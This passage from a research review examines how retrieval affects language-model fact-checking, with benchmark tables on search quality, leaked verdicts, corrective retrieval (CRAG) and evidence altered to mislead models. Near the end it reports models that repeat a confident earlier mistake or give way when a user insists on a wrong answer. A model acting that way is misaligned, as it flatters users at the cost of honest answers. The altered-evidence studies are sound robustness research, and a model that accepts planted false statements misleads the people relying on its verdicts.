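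The system adds the results of each query to *E* and repeats the step. After a set number of searches, the model has to answer. *E* is empty at the start, so a confident model can give a verdict without searching.

The table compares FIRE with SAFE, a system that makes a fixed number of searches for every claim. All three rows use GPT-4o. The scores are F1 for the label "false" on three sets of short factual statements, and the cost covers all 559 statements.

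| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 | $9.27 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | $3.95 |
| FIRE without search | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | $1.70 |

FIRE performed about as well as SAFE for less than half the cost. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, its search costs were on average 16.5 times lower than the other systems'. But as the last row shows, GPT-4o did slightly better on two of the three datasets from memory alone, probably because they consist largely of common knowledge. This suggests that those two datasets hardly test searching. The datasets also use only the labels true and false, and for BingCheck the researchers left out statements that the evidence neither supported nor refuted. The results therefore support skipping unnecessary searches on easy statements, but they provide much less evidence about contested claims.

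Usmanova and colleagues tried a similar method on two harder datasets, AVeriTeC and ClimateCheck. ClimateCheck contains social-media claims about climate change, with scientific abstracts as evidence. The method did better than a single search on AVeriTeC, but on both datasets it did far worse than a system given the annotators' own evidence, so repeated searching still missed much of the evidence needed for a verdict. None of the teams in the 2026 competition ran a controlled comparison of repeated and one-time questioning, so there is still little evidence on whether repeated questioning works better.

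The value of writing questions before searching is also uncertain. The two best teams in 2025 generated their questions only after retrieving evidence, and CTU AIC searched with the claim itself. However, all the teams searched a collection that the organisers had built partly by using the annotators' own questions and answers as Google queries, so good questions had already helped gather the evidence.

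### How the wording of the claim steers the search

If the system starts without a draft, the model's own first answer cannot distort the queries, but the claim still can, because every query derives from it. Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, a benchmark presented in 2025 at INLG, a conference on language generation. They took claims from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact in neutral, social-media and emotional styles. One neutral claim is that face masks can cause low oxygen levels. In the emotional version, the writer is "really scared" of wearing one and adds hashtags.

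The table shows how often the top search result was the correct fact-checking article. The hybrid retriever combines the sparse and dense methods, and the last retriever uses a language model to represent the text. For the final column, another model first reduced each emotional post to its main factual claim.

| Retriever | Neutral | Social media | Emotional | Emotional, reduced to the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
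| Sparse | 90.3% | 77.0% | 77.8% | 83.5% |
| Dense | 90.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
| Hybrid | 96.6% | 93.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Language model | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

Style alone lowered the sparse retriever's score by about 13 points and the best retriever's by only about two. Isolating the fact recovered part of the loss for the sparse retriever but made little difference for the stronger ones.

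The search was much harder without fact-checks. With passages from fact-checking articles, the best retriever placed a relevant passage in its top ten for every claim. When Russo and colleagues removed those articles and kept only the sources they cited, it did so for 68.3% of neutral claims and 63.7% of emotional ones.

The benchmark also compared five open models that wrote short explanations of whether a claim was true. Llama 2 13B, the largest, stayed closest to the evidence and to the professional explanations on most automatic measures. Fine-tuning brought its explanations even closer to the professional ones. However, three human evaluators found the versions without fine-tuning more informative, but preferred the fine-tuned and professional texts for matching the emotion of the post. These scores measure the quality of the explanations, not how often each model reached the right verdict.

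Because Russo and colleagues changed the tone of each claim but not what it asserted, their results do not show whether searching with a false claim retrieves pages that agree with it. In RARR, a search about peaches returned an article that repeated the draft's error, which suggests that it can. A truth-seeking pipeline that searches with the claim's own words runs the same risk as a corrective pipeline that searches with its draft.

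### How memory affects the reading

The model also uses its stored knowledge when it weighs evidence, and FIRE relies on this deliberately. A model that assigns high confidence to a false claim can return a verdict without searching, which leaves the error unchecked. Xie and colleagues examined 135 of FIRE's errors and attributed 16 to incorrect knowledge stored in the model.

In other systems, the influence of retrieved evidence is harder to see. Usmanova and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B labelled 64.0% of AVeriTeC claims correctly from the claim alone and 70.8% with retrieved passages, so it could reach much of its accuracy without evidence. Some of that accuracy comes from clues in the phrasing of the claims rather than from memory. A simple classifier given only the words of each claim reached a macro-F1 of 37.1 on AVeriTeC, compared with 23.3 for random guessing.

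Claims newer than the model's knowledge cutoff offer a cleaner test of whether a system relies on retrieved evidence. HUMANE's winning system in 2026 used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and wrote its questions and answers in a single step. Cao and colleagues could not tell whether the answers came from the evidence or from the model's memory, so they split the results by date. The system scored 53.3% on the 330 claims from before the cutoff and 72.7% on those from after it, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on memory. But only 22 claims came after the cutoff, and Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence about recent events may be easier to find. Easier searches could mask any loss in accuracy from having no memory of the events.

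## How much does the verdict depend on the quality of the search?

When a search finds nothing relevant, the model has to rely on memory or decline to answer. A search can also return text that doesn't settle the claim, and the model may base a verdict on it anyway. Sometimes the search returns an article in which a fact-checker has already given the verdict. That helps someone who only wants the answer, but it means a test can't show whether the system can judge a claim that nobody has checked yet.

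In several experiments, poor search results made models more likely to give a verdict and more often wrong when they gave one.

### When the right documents are missing

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles. A program turned sentences with citations into questions, and the pages cited for each sentence are the documents a search should find. The questions ask for short answers, not verdicts on claims, but the design shows what models do when a search fails. One fifth of the questions contain a false premise. For example, one asks which geological formation in Peru contains a certain fossil, but Peru is the wrong country, inserted by the program.

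Each model received five documents and could answer "I don't know". Retrieval counted as correct if all the cited pages were among the five. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Model | Right answers, correct retrieval | Right answers, incorrect retrieval | Wrong answers, correct retrieval | Wrong answers, incorrect retrieval | No answer, correct retrieval | No answer, incorrect retrieval |
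|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 55.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 45.3 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 | 38.4 | 22.4 | 31.0 | 3.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.8 | 38.4 | 26.3 | 35.3 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 | 25.2 | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 3.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 29.7 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
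| Llama 4 Scout | 70.2 | 33.3 | 25.7 | 36.6 | 4.1 | 30.1 |

With incorrect retrieval, every model's share of right answers fell by between 27 and 41 points. Do and colleagues argue that the models did not hallucinate more, because they often identified the documents as irrelevant and declined to answer. That holds for GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3, but the other six models gave more wrong answers, in one case 11 points more. When the models did answer, they were also wrong more often. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on the questions it answered rose from 27% with correct retrieval to 48% with incorrect retrieval, and GPT-5's rose from 16% to 25%.

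"Incorrect retrieval" includes searches that found only one of two cited pages, or an uncited page with the same information. This probably explains why, on questions without a false premise that a model could not answer from memory, it still gave the right answer in 40% to 54% of cases after an incorrect retrieval. When a model did know the answer from memory, it was right in 68% to 90% of cases after an incorrect retrieval, so bad documents led some models to miss questions they could have answered without them.

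Retrieving more documents can increase errors. When Do and colleagues retrieved more for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, the models gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Ranking the documents better helped. The choice of retriever also matters, especially across languages. On a 100-point scale that rewards placing the right pages near the top, keyword search had the highest score of four retrievers, 75.6, when the cited pages were in English. When the pages were in other languages, it scored 13.4, while the best retriever scored 53.6.

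### Irrelevant results and unfounded verdicts

A test on claims shows the same readiness to answer. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two models write news stories from prompts that contained an error, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories into atomic claims by hand and checked each one themselves. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five results from a Google search that used the claim as the query.

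| GPT-4o's assessment | True claims: memory | True claims: search | False claims: memory | False claims: search | All: memory | All: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 143 | 111 | 201 | 371 | 344 | 482 |
| Right verdict, wrong reasoning | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 | 33 | 92 |
| No assessment | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 | 315 | 112 |
| Total | 165 | 165 | 532 | 532 | 697 | 697 |

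With search, the number of claims that GPT-4o could not assess fell from 315 to 112, but the number it got wrong rose from 33 to 92. Among the claims it did assess, the error rate rose from 8.6% to 15.7%.

All of the improvement came from false claims. Search made the results worse on true claims, where right assessments fell from 143 to 111 and wrong ones rose from 4 to 24. GPT-4o seems to have treated a lack of confirmation as evidence against a claim. This raises accuracy here because three quarters of the claims are false. Always answering "false" would be right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o with search.

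The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. The prompt introduced "related search snippets" but listed none, which Yao and colleagues think may have suggested to the model that the claim was false. One claim quoted the town manager of Watertown, Massachusetts. GPT-4o rejected it and said that the president of the town council had made the statement, although it had no search result to support this.

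Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to missing results and 27 to faulty reasoning. In one case of irrelevant results, the claim was that the first in a series of shark attacks off Maine in 2024 took place at Old Orchard Beach. The search found reports of an earlier fatal attack in the state, and GPT-4o rejected the claim because it took "first" to mean the first ever in Maine. In a case of faulty reasoning, GPT-4o called a claim about a tennis player's seeding false, then quoted a result that supported the claim and ended by calling it accurate.

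The damage a poor search does to a model's verdicts depends on how poor the search is and how much the model already knows. Usmanova and colleagues found that keyword search put only about 6% of the relevant scientific abstracts in its top five results for the climate claims in ClimateCheck. Llama 3.1 70B judged 53.9% of those claims correctly with no evidence and 34.5% with the retrieved abstracts.

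Poor retrieval also hurts stronger models. Usmanova and colleagues also gave 63 AVeriTeC claims to Claude Opus 4.8. It labelled 81.0% correctly from the claim alone, 87.3% with the annotators' evidence and only 38.1% with poorly retrieved text. Ideal evidence therefore raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while poor retrieval lowered it by 43. The sample is small, and the model's training data may well have included some of these claims, or articles checking them, which would inflate its score from the claim alone. Even so, the drop of 27 correct labels out of 63 with poor retrieval is too large to dismiss as chance.

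Retrieval helps much more when the model knows little about the subject. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a small system that checks spoken claims about subjects such as state traffic law, on which its model was often confident and wrong. The system judged 80.1% of 141 test claims correctly. Without retrieval, accuracy was 20.6 points lower, and serious errors, such as calling a true claim false, rose from 5 to 20. Replacing the retriever with plain keyword search lowered accuracy by 14 points. The full system's most common error was to answer wrongly that its documents did not cover the claim. It did this 23 times, 13 of them after the search had missed the relevant passage.

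### Telling search errors from reading errors

You cannot tell from a wrong verdict alone whether the search or the model caused the error. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by checking the same 293 claims against small and large collections of text. The claims came from FEVER, its successor FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and the model was a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The small collections contained only the annotators' evidence, so almost any search would find it. The large collections were all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages, for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, and the archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim.

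With the small collections, a single search followed by a verdict reached 81.0% accuracy on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. With the large ones, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower. The Wikipedia results (FEVER and FEVER 2.0) show the effect of collection size more clearly, because the AVeriTeC collections also differed in content. The small ones held the annotators' own answers, while the large ones held raw web pages and often lacked some of the pages the annotators had cited.

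On the Wikipedia datasets, the loss came from claims whose correct label is "not enough information". The small collection had nothing on the subject of most of these claims, so the model could easily decline to judge them. Wikipedia has something on almost any subject, and the model probably mistook related text for evidence. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini likewise declined less often when Do and colleagues gave them more documents.

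A successful search did not guarantee a right verdict either. With the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the model had all of the annotators' evidence. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself declined to give a verdict. In the other 18 it gave one, but the system's checking rules replaced it. One of the claims was that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have contributed to the country. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly, but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict did not match the reasoning, the rules changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

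Pavlíček and colleagues also tried systems that could search again, which used two to nine times as many model calls. None made up for the accuracy lost with the large collections, although the sample was too small to rule out modest gains. Finding the right passage may not be enough, because *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that accuracy also depends on how the prompt presents the evidence.

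### Evidence that gives the answer away

Some evidence makes a test too easy. A fact-checking article contains both the facts and the verdict, so a model that receives it can copy the verdict without weighing the facts. Researchers call this leakage. Pavlíček and colleagues cite Glockner and colleagues, who found leaked evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset.

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much leakage inflates scores. They had annotators edit 3,000 PolitiFact articles to delete the verdicts, the comments on whether the claim was true and any conclusions that repeated earlier text. They dropped 18 articles that no longer contained enough information, which left a dataset, Politi-Fact-Only, of 2,982 claims spread almost evenly over five labels from "true" to "false". One claim is that a photo shows a crash in Eminence,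 Indiana. The original article says that the picture "is being mischaracterized". With that comment deleted, a model has to notice that the photographer took it in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier.

The table shows macro-F1 for three ways of using Llama 3.1 70B. HiSS, an earlier method, splits a claim into parts and asks questions about each. RAV is the researchers' own system.

| Method | Full articles | Filtered articles | Fall in points |
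|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.17 | 31.60 | 25.57 |
| HiSS | 60.53 | 22.64 | 37.89 |
| RAV | 45.04 | 41.55 | 3.49 |

HiSS had the highest score with the full articles, but with the filtered ones it did little better than random guessing, which would score about 20.

Shukla and colleagues report an average fall in macro-F1 of 11.39%. This figure is in percentage points, since it equals the average difference in macro-F1 across the eight configurations they tested on both versions. Their figures for single systems, such as 62.59% for HiSS, are relative falls and cannot be compared with it. The average also understates the effect of leakage, because one of the eight configurations, a version of RAV, answered from memory and saw no article. Without it, the average fall is 13.6 points.

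RAV (Recon-Answer-Verify) divides the work among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first writes a simple question about the claim without seeing the evidence, and the second answers it from the article. They repeat this up to ten times. The third agent then chooses a label from the questions and answers alone. It never reads the article, which probably protects RAV from leakage. The exact size of RAV's advantage is uncertain. The version that answered from memory scored four points differently on the two datasets, even though the filtering could not have affected it, so a fall of 3.5 points may be partly or wholly due to chance.

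RAV receives the article as its evidence in these tests, so it doesn't search. Three people reviewed 180 of its wrong verdicts and agreed on the cause of 105. They still attributed 42% of those 105 to missing or insufficient evidence, and the rest to one of the agents.

The filtering is imperfect. Some deleted sentences may have contained useful reasoning as well as a verdict, and removing them would exaggerate the effect of leakage. Some hints also remain. One filtered article, on a claim rated "mostly true", still says that Senator John McCain overstates a problem, "but not by much". In everyday use, a system should read a fact-check if it finds one, but a high score on claims with published fact-checks is weak evidence of how well it will judge a new rumour that nobody has checked yet.

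### Corrective RAG as a repair for poor searches

Corrective RAG (CRAG), the method of Yan and colleagues, tries to catch a poor search before the answering model reads the results. A grader, a small language model with 0.77 billion parameters, scores how relevant each document is to the question. Yan and colleagues trained it on PopQA, a dataset of short questions about people, places and works. The relevant examples were passages from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, and the irrelevant ones were other search results that resembled the question.

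For a question *x* and retrieved documents *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, usually ten, the grader *E* gives each document a score *s*ᵢ = *E*(*x*, *d*ᵢ) between −1 and 1. The system compares the highest score with an upper threshold *u* and a lower threshold *l*:

- **Correct**, if max *s*ᵢ > *u*: the system keeps the retrieved documents and filters them.
- **Incorrect**, if max *s*ᵢ < *l*: it discards them all and searches the web.
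- **Ambiguous**, in all other cases: it filters the documents and also searches the web.

For PubHealth, a set of true-or-false health claims, *u* was 0.5 and *l* was −0.91. One good document is therefore enough for "Correct", but "Incorrect" requires the grader to rate every document as almost certainly useless.

To filter the documents, CRAG cuts them into strips of a few sentences and scores each strip with the same grader. It drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most five and joins them in their original order. For the web search, ChatGPT reduces the question to at most three keywords. CRAG then takes the top Google results, preferring Wikipedia, and uses the grader to select paragraphs from them.

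Suppose a user asks whether Paul Pogba quit international football over President Macron's remarks, and the first search covers only a fixed copy of Wikipedia. With invented scores, CRAG might proceed as follows:

1. The search returns passages on Pogba's international career (0.2), the French squad (−0.6) and Macron's presidency (−0.97).
2. The highest score, 0.2, lies between −0.91 and 0.5, so the action is "Ambiguous".
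3. The system keeps a strip about Pogba's matches for France (0.1) and drops one about his childhood (−0.8).
4. ChatGPT writes the query "Paul Pogba, international retirement, Macron", and the web search returns the Mehr article that reports his retirement and the BBC report of his denial.
5. Both pages deal with exactly this question, so the grader scores paragraphs from both highly.
6. The model reads the Wikipedia strip, the false report and the denial, and writes its answer.

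CRAG improved the evidence here, because the first search returned nothing about the rumour. The model still has to determine which of the two articles is right, because CRAG does not.

### What CRAG achieved in 2024

Yan and colleagues compared CRAG with plain RAG and with *Self-RAG* (2023), an earlier method that trains a model to produce special markers as it writes. The markers record whether a search is needed, whether a passage is relevant and how fully the passage supports what the model has written. CRAG does not require training the answering model in this way, so it can work with an ordinary model or be added to Self-RAG.

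The table gives accuracy in per cent. The PopQA test questions concern obscure subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

| Model | Method | PopQA | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory only | 29.3 | 70.1 |
| ChatGPT | Plain RAG | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain RAG | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | CRAG | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| Llama 2 7B with Self-RAG training | Plain RAG | 52.8 | 39.0 |
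| Llama 2 7B with Self-RAG training | CRAG | 59.8 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 7B with Self-RAG training | Self-RAG | 54.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 2 7B with Self-RAG training | Self-RAG and CRAG | 61.8 | 74.8 |

Retrieval raised ChatGPT's score by 21.5 points on obscure facts but lowered it by 15.4 points on the health claims in PubHealth. Without retrieval, ChatGPT did much better on the health claims than on the obscure facts, so weak documents could turn more of its correct answers into wrong ones.

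CRAG's most striking result, a rise from 39.0% to 75.6% on PubHealth, probably exaggerates how much the model's judgement improved. Guessing would score about 50% on true-or-false questions, so the 39.0% suggests that poor judgement was not the only problem. Yan and colleagues found that Llama 2 without the special training often failed to print "True" or "False", and it scored 0.7% on PubHealth with the Self-RAG method. Similar failures may have lowered the starting score of 39.0%. Self-RAG is a fairer comparison, and CRAG beat it by 3.2 points on PubHealth.

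Most of CRAG's gain on PopQA came from removing irrelevant text, and much less came from searching further. With the Self-RAG-trained model, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 54.2% without document filtering. The choice between three actions mattered less, since accuracy was still 58.0% when the system treated every search as "Ambiguous" and always used both sources. Adding web results to plain RAG raised its score only from 52.8% to 53.8%.

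All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest. But it still seems necessary to keep irrelevant text away from the model, judging by how poor retrieval affected Claude Opus 4.8.

### Why relevance is not truth

CRAG's grader learned to recognise passages about the subject of a question, but its training didn't reward it for telling true passages from false ones on the same subject. If the first search in the Pogba example had returned the Mehr article with a score of 0.8, CRAG would have chosen the action "Correct" and skipped the web search, and the model would never have received the BBC report. Misleading documents are by definition relevant, so a false article that addresses the claim directly can prevent the search that might have exposed it.

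The grader may judge relevance mainly by whether the names in the question match those in the document, and less by similarity of meaning. Yalavarthi (2026) found this pattern in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, after rebuilding CRAG from freely available parts and analysing which words influenced the scores. The grader also transferred poorly to science questions. Its reliance on names is a concern for health claims, because a claim such as "face masks cause low oxygen levels" names no person or place that the grader could match. Yan and colleagues nevertheless used the grader on PubHealth without retraining it, and changed only the thresholds.

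On PopQA, CRAG's grader judged the quality of search results correctly in 84.3% of cases, compared with 64.7% for the best of three ChatGPT prompts. But this measures how well it tells useful searches from useless ones, and a perfect score would still leave false documents in the prompt. Self-RAG has the same gap, because its markers record whether a passage supports the model's answer, and a false passage can fully support a false answer. CRAG takes a source's reliability into account only by preferring Wikipedia in its web search, which it runs only when the grader has judged the first results inadequate.

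## When does retrieved evidence overturn a correct verdict?

A model that would judge a claim correctly from memory can reach the wrong verdict after reading a misleading document, which is called a harmful override. In a beneficial correction, retrieved evidence leads the model to the right verdict on a claim it would have misjudged from memory. Retrieval raises accuracy only if corrections outnumber overrides, and an accuracy score alone doesn't show how many of each occurred.

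### The arithmetic of overrides

Let *a* be the model's closed-book accuracy, *h* the share of its correct answers that the evidence overturns, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that the evidence corrects. Then

accuracy after retrieval = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

Suppose a model judges 70 of 100 claims correctly from memory, with an override rate *h* of 0.1 and a correction rate *b* of 0.2. Retrieval overturns 7 of the 70 correct verdicts and corrects 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, even though the correction rate is twice the override rate.

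Retrieval improves accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*b* is larger than *ah*, which means

*b* > *h* × *a*/(1 − *a*)

For retrieval to improve a model with a closed-book accuracy of 50%, the share of wrong verdicts it corrects (*b*) only has to exceed the share of correct verdicts it overturns (*h*). At 70% accuracy, *b* has to be more than 2.3 times *h*, and at 90% more than nine times, because the model starts with nine correct verdicts for every wrong one. If evidence overturned more than 11% of the 90% model's correct verdicts, retrieval would lower its accuracy even if it corrected every error.

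The same search can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. A strong model may also be better at recognising false documents, which would lower its *h*, so the three quantities are not independent. For very recent claims, *a* is low for any model, so even a mediocre search may help.

The formula also gives a minimum for *h* when a study reports only accuracy. If accuracy falls from *a* to *a′*, the evidence must have overturned at least (*a* − *a′*)/*a* of the correct verdicts. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 poorly retrieved text, which by this formula overturned at least 53% of the model's correct verdicts.

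### RAGuard: political claims and Reddit discussions

*Worse than Zero-shot?*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, introduced RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims from PolitiFact with documents from Reddit discussions. The misinformation in these discussions arose naturally, whereas earlier benchmarks had relied on artificial errors. The dataset labels each document as supporting, misleading or unrelated. All eight models tested judged the claims less accurately with retrieval than without it.

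Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5% of the claims correctly without retrieved documents. Its accuracy fell to 68.6% with five retrieved documents and to 36.0% when it received only misleading ones. These drops mean that the five documents overturned at least 8% of its correct verdicts, and the misleading ones at least 52%. Corrective RAG (CRAG) filters documents by relevance, not truth, and Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 50.6% without retrieval to 37.2% with CRAG.

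The 36.0% partly reflects RAGuard's labelling method, which counts a document as misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict after reading it. Other models will probably make many of the same mistakes. A document with no false statements could also get the label if GPT-4 misread it. The figure therefore describes a worst case and doesn't measure how often an ordinary search would overturn a verdict.

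The fall to 68.6% is a better guide to ordinary use, although Reddit is an unusual place to look for evidence. A web search would also return news reports and official figures.

The models may also have memorised some of PolitiFact's verdicts, since many of the claims are old. That would raise closed-book accuracy and leave retrieval with fewer errors to correct. On new claims, the same models would be less accurate without retrieval, and the same kind of search might help them. Human annotators did better than the models, but the human study was too small to measure the gap reliably.

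### RAG-Stress: changing one statement

The models tested in RAGuard are now several generations old. Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested newer ones in *RAG-Stress* (October 2026), with tighter control over the evidence. For each question, they took a passage that supports the correct answer and changed only one statement, so that the passage supports a particular wrong answer. In their invented example, they change the city where the Aster Institute began from Northbridge to Southbridge.

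The researchers first asked each model the questions without any documents. They then measured the misleading rate on the questions that the model had answered correctly:

misleading rate = (correct answers that the model replaces with the planted one) / (all its correct closed-book answers)

The misleading rate is a narrow version of *h*, because it leaves out correct answers that turn into some other wrong answer.

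Each model was tested under two instructions. The document-first instruction told it to treat the documents as its primary source and to answer "even if the documents appear mistaken". The sceptical instruction let it use the documents but told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". In one example, Llama 3 8B correctly answered Tomb Raider from memory. Given a passage altered to say Uncharted, it kept its answer under the sceptical instruction but switched to Uncharted under the document-first one.

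The fifteen systems were seven large models available through commercial services, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents. Developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the agents to search. In this test, the agents could not search and received the same fixed passages as the other systems. The table gives each group's average misleading rate, in per cent, calculated from the published results for three sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions.

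| Systems | Instruction | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | Document-first | 21.9 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| Commercial models | Sceptical | 9.8 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Open models | Document-first | 37.0 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Open models | Sceptical | 24.5 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| Search agents | Document-first | 48.0 | 49.9 | 45.5 |
| Search agents | Sceptical | 37.6 | 40.0 | 35.5 |

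On all three datasets, every system had a lower misleading rate under the sceptical instruction than under the document-first one. On TriviaQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rates of the fifteen systems, 15.9% under the document-first instruction and 5.9% under the sceptical one. Search-R1, a search agent, had the highest, at 49.6% and 41.3%.

The document-first instruction had no visible benefit to offset this. With unaltered TriviaQA passages, the two instructions gave almost the same accuracy, differing on average by half a point or less in each group. Apparently, a model can use good documents without being told to trust them.

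Training on search may make agents rely more on search results, which would explain their high rates. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare the agents with the same models before that training, so differences in size or general ability could also explain them. The systems' rates also cover different sets of questions, because each rate includes only the questions that system could answer from memory.

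The difference between the two instructions persisted across several checks. Human annotators examined 1,000 altered passages and found that 88.1% were fluent, clearly supported the wrong answer and had no other defect. The difference was slightly larger on these passages alone. Two rewordings of each instruction produced similar differences in the two models tested. On medical exam questions in English and Chinese, all fifteen systems were again easier to mislead under the document-first instruction.

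The position of the altered statement also mattered. Under the document-first instruction, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 37.0% when the statement was at the end of the passage and 30.3% when it was in the middle. In a closer check on 300 questions, the end was again the most harmful position under this instruction, but there was no clear difference between the beginning and the middle.

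All of these tests use quiz or exam questions, not fact-checks. The answer to a trivia question is usually a name that the model can or can't give without retrieval, whereas a contested claim may depend on several pieces of evidence. A new rumour also rarely conflicts with a "well-known fact" that would make the model less likely to accept the document.

### Altered evidence for real claims

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, used 190 claims in each of four languages, all of which professional fact-checkers had examined. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which a model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in different ways and gave them to two small models. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B at the lighter of two damage levels, unless stated otherwise.

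| Evidence | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in German |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged article | 80.0% | 70.5% |
| Details changed in the most relevant sentences | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| The same, heavier damage | 16.8% | 24.2% |

Missing or irrelevant text did much less harm than false details. Deleting the sentences most similar to the claim lowered English accuracy to 55.8%. In German, accuracy was 49.5% after random deletions and 66.8% after random sentences replaced part of the article. A model missing important evidence can still use the rest of the article, but false details point it towards the wrong verdict.

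Shah did not test the models without evidence, so it isn't clear how many of these errors were harmful overrides and how many the models would have made anyway. The labels are also extremely unbalanced. In English, 181 of the 190 claims are labeled "refuted", so accuracy mostly measures how often the model chose that label. And the prompt asked the models to base their reasoning on the documents, so a model that followed this instruction would often have to change its verdict when the facts in the article changed.

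Two stronger models also graded the explanations. These grades fell more slowly than accuracy as the evidence got worse, so a wrong verdict could still come with reasoning that looked sound.

### Overrides and corrections in the same audit

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report a separate audit that also covers questions the models got wrong from memory. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B.

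| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right from memory | 338 | 259 |
| Harmful override, sceptical instruction | 50.5% | 54.2% |
| Harmful override, document-first instruction | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| Questions wrong from memory | 162 | 241 |
| Beneficial correction, sceptical instruction | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Beneficial correction, document-first instruction | 70.4% | 73.0% |

The document-first instruction raised harmful overrides by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. It did not detectably increase beneficial corrections, since the 95% confidence intervals for both models included zero.

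These figures are not valid values for *h* and *b* in the formula, because the audit measured overrides with altered passages and corrections with unaltered ones, while a real search returns both kinds of passage. The net effect therefore depends on how often the evidence is misleading, which the audit did not measure.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a closed-book accuracy of 70%. With good evidence, it keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 70% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rises to 84%. With misleading evidence, it keeps half of its right answers and corrects none of the others, so its accuracy falls to 35%. If *m* is the share of questions with misleading evidence, accuracy after retrieval is

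0.84(1 − *m*) + 0.35*m*

This drops below 70% once *m* exceeds about 29%. If a document-first instruction raised the override rate with misleading evidence from 50% to 64%, this limit on *m* would fall to about 24%. A system that searches carefully selected sources might stay well below either limit, while one that searches social media for a viral rumour might not.

### When good evidence fails to correct an error

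Models can fail to correct a wrong answer even when the right one is in the prompt. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded wrong closed-book answers that four open models gave to difficult research questions. They then gave the models passages containing the right answer, in some cases after showing the model its earlier mistake.

Nvidia's Nemotron was 16.1 points less accurate when the conversation showed the assistant confidently giving the wrong answer than when it contained the same passages and no earlier answer. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. When gpt-oss-120b lost a correct answer this way, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

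Models kept their earlier answers more often when the evidence was weak. Some passages were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. When models gave an answer with these passages, they repeated the earlier mistake in 81.8% of cases if the conversation presented it confidently, and in 58.6% if it presented it as a guess.

These results are a concern for corrective pipelines, which begin with this kind of draft. Showing the model a confident draft alongside the evidence may lower *b*, even if the search is excellent. Hiding the draft while the model answers verification questions, as Dhuliawala and colleagues did in Chain-of-Verification, should reduce the risk. Pagadala and colleagues tested questions with short answers, so the size of the effect on fact-checks is unknown.

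### Conflicts that the user never hears about

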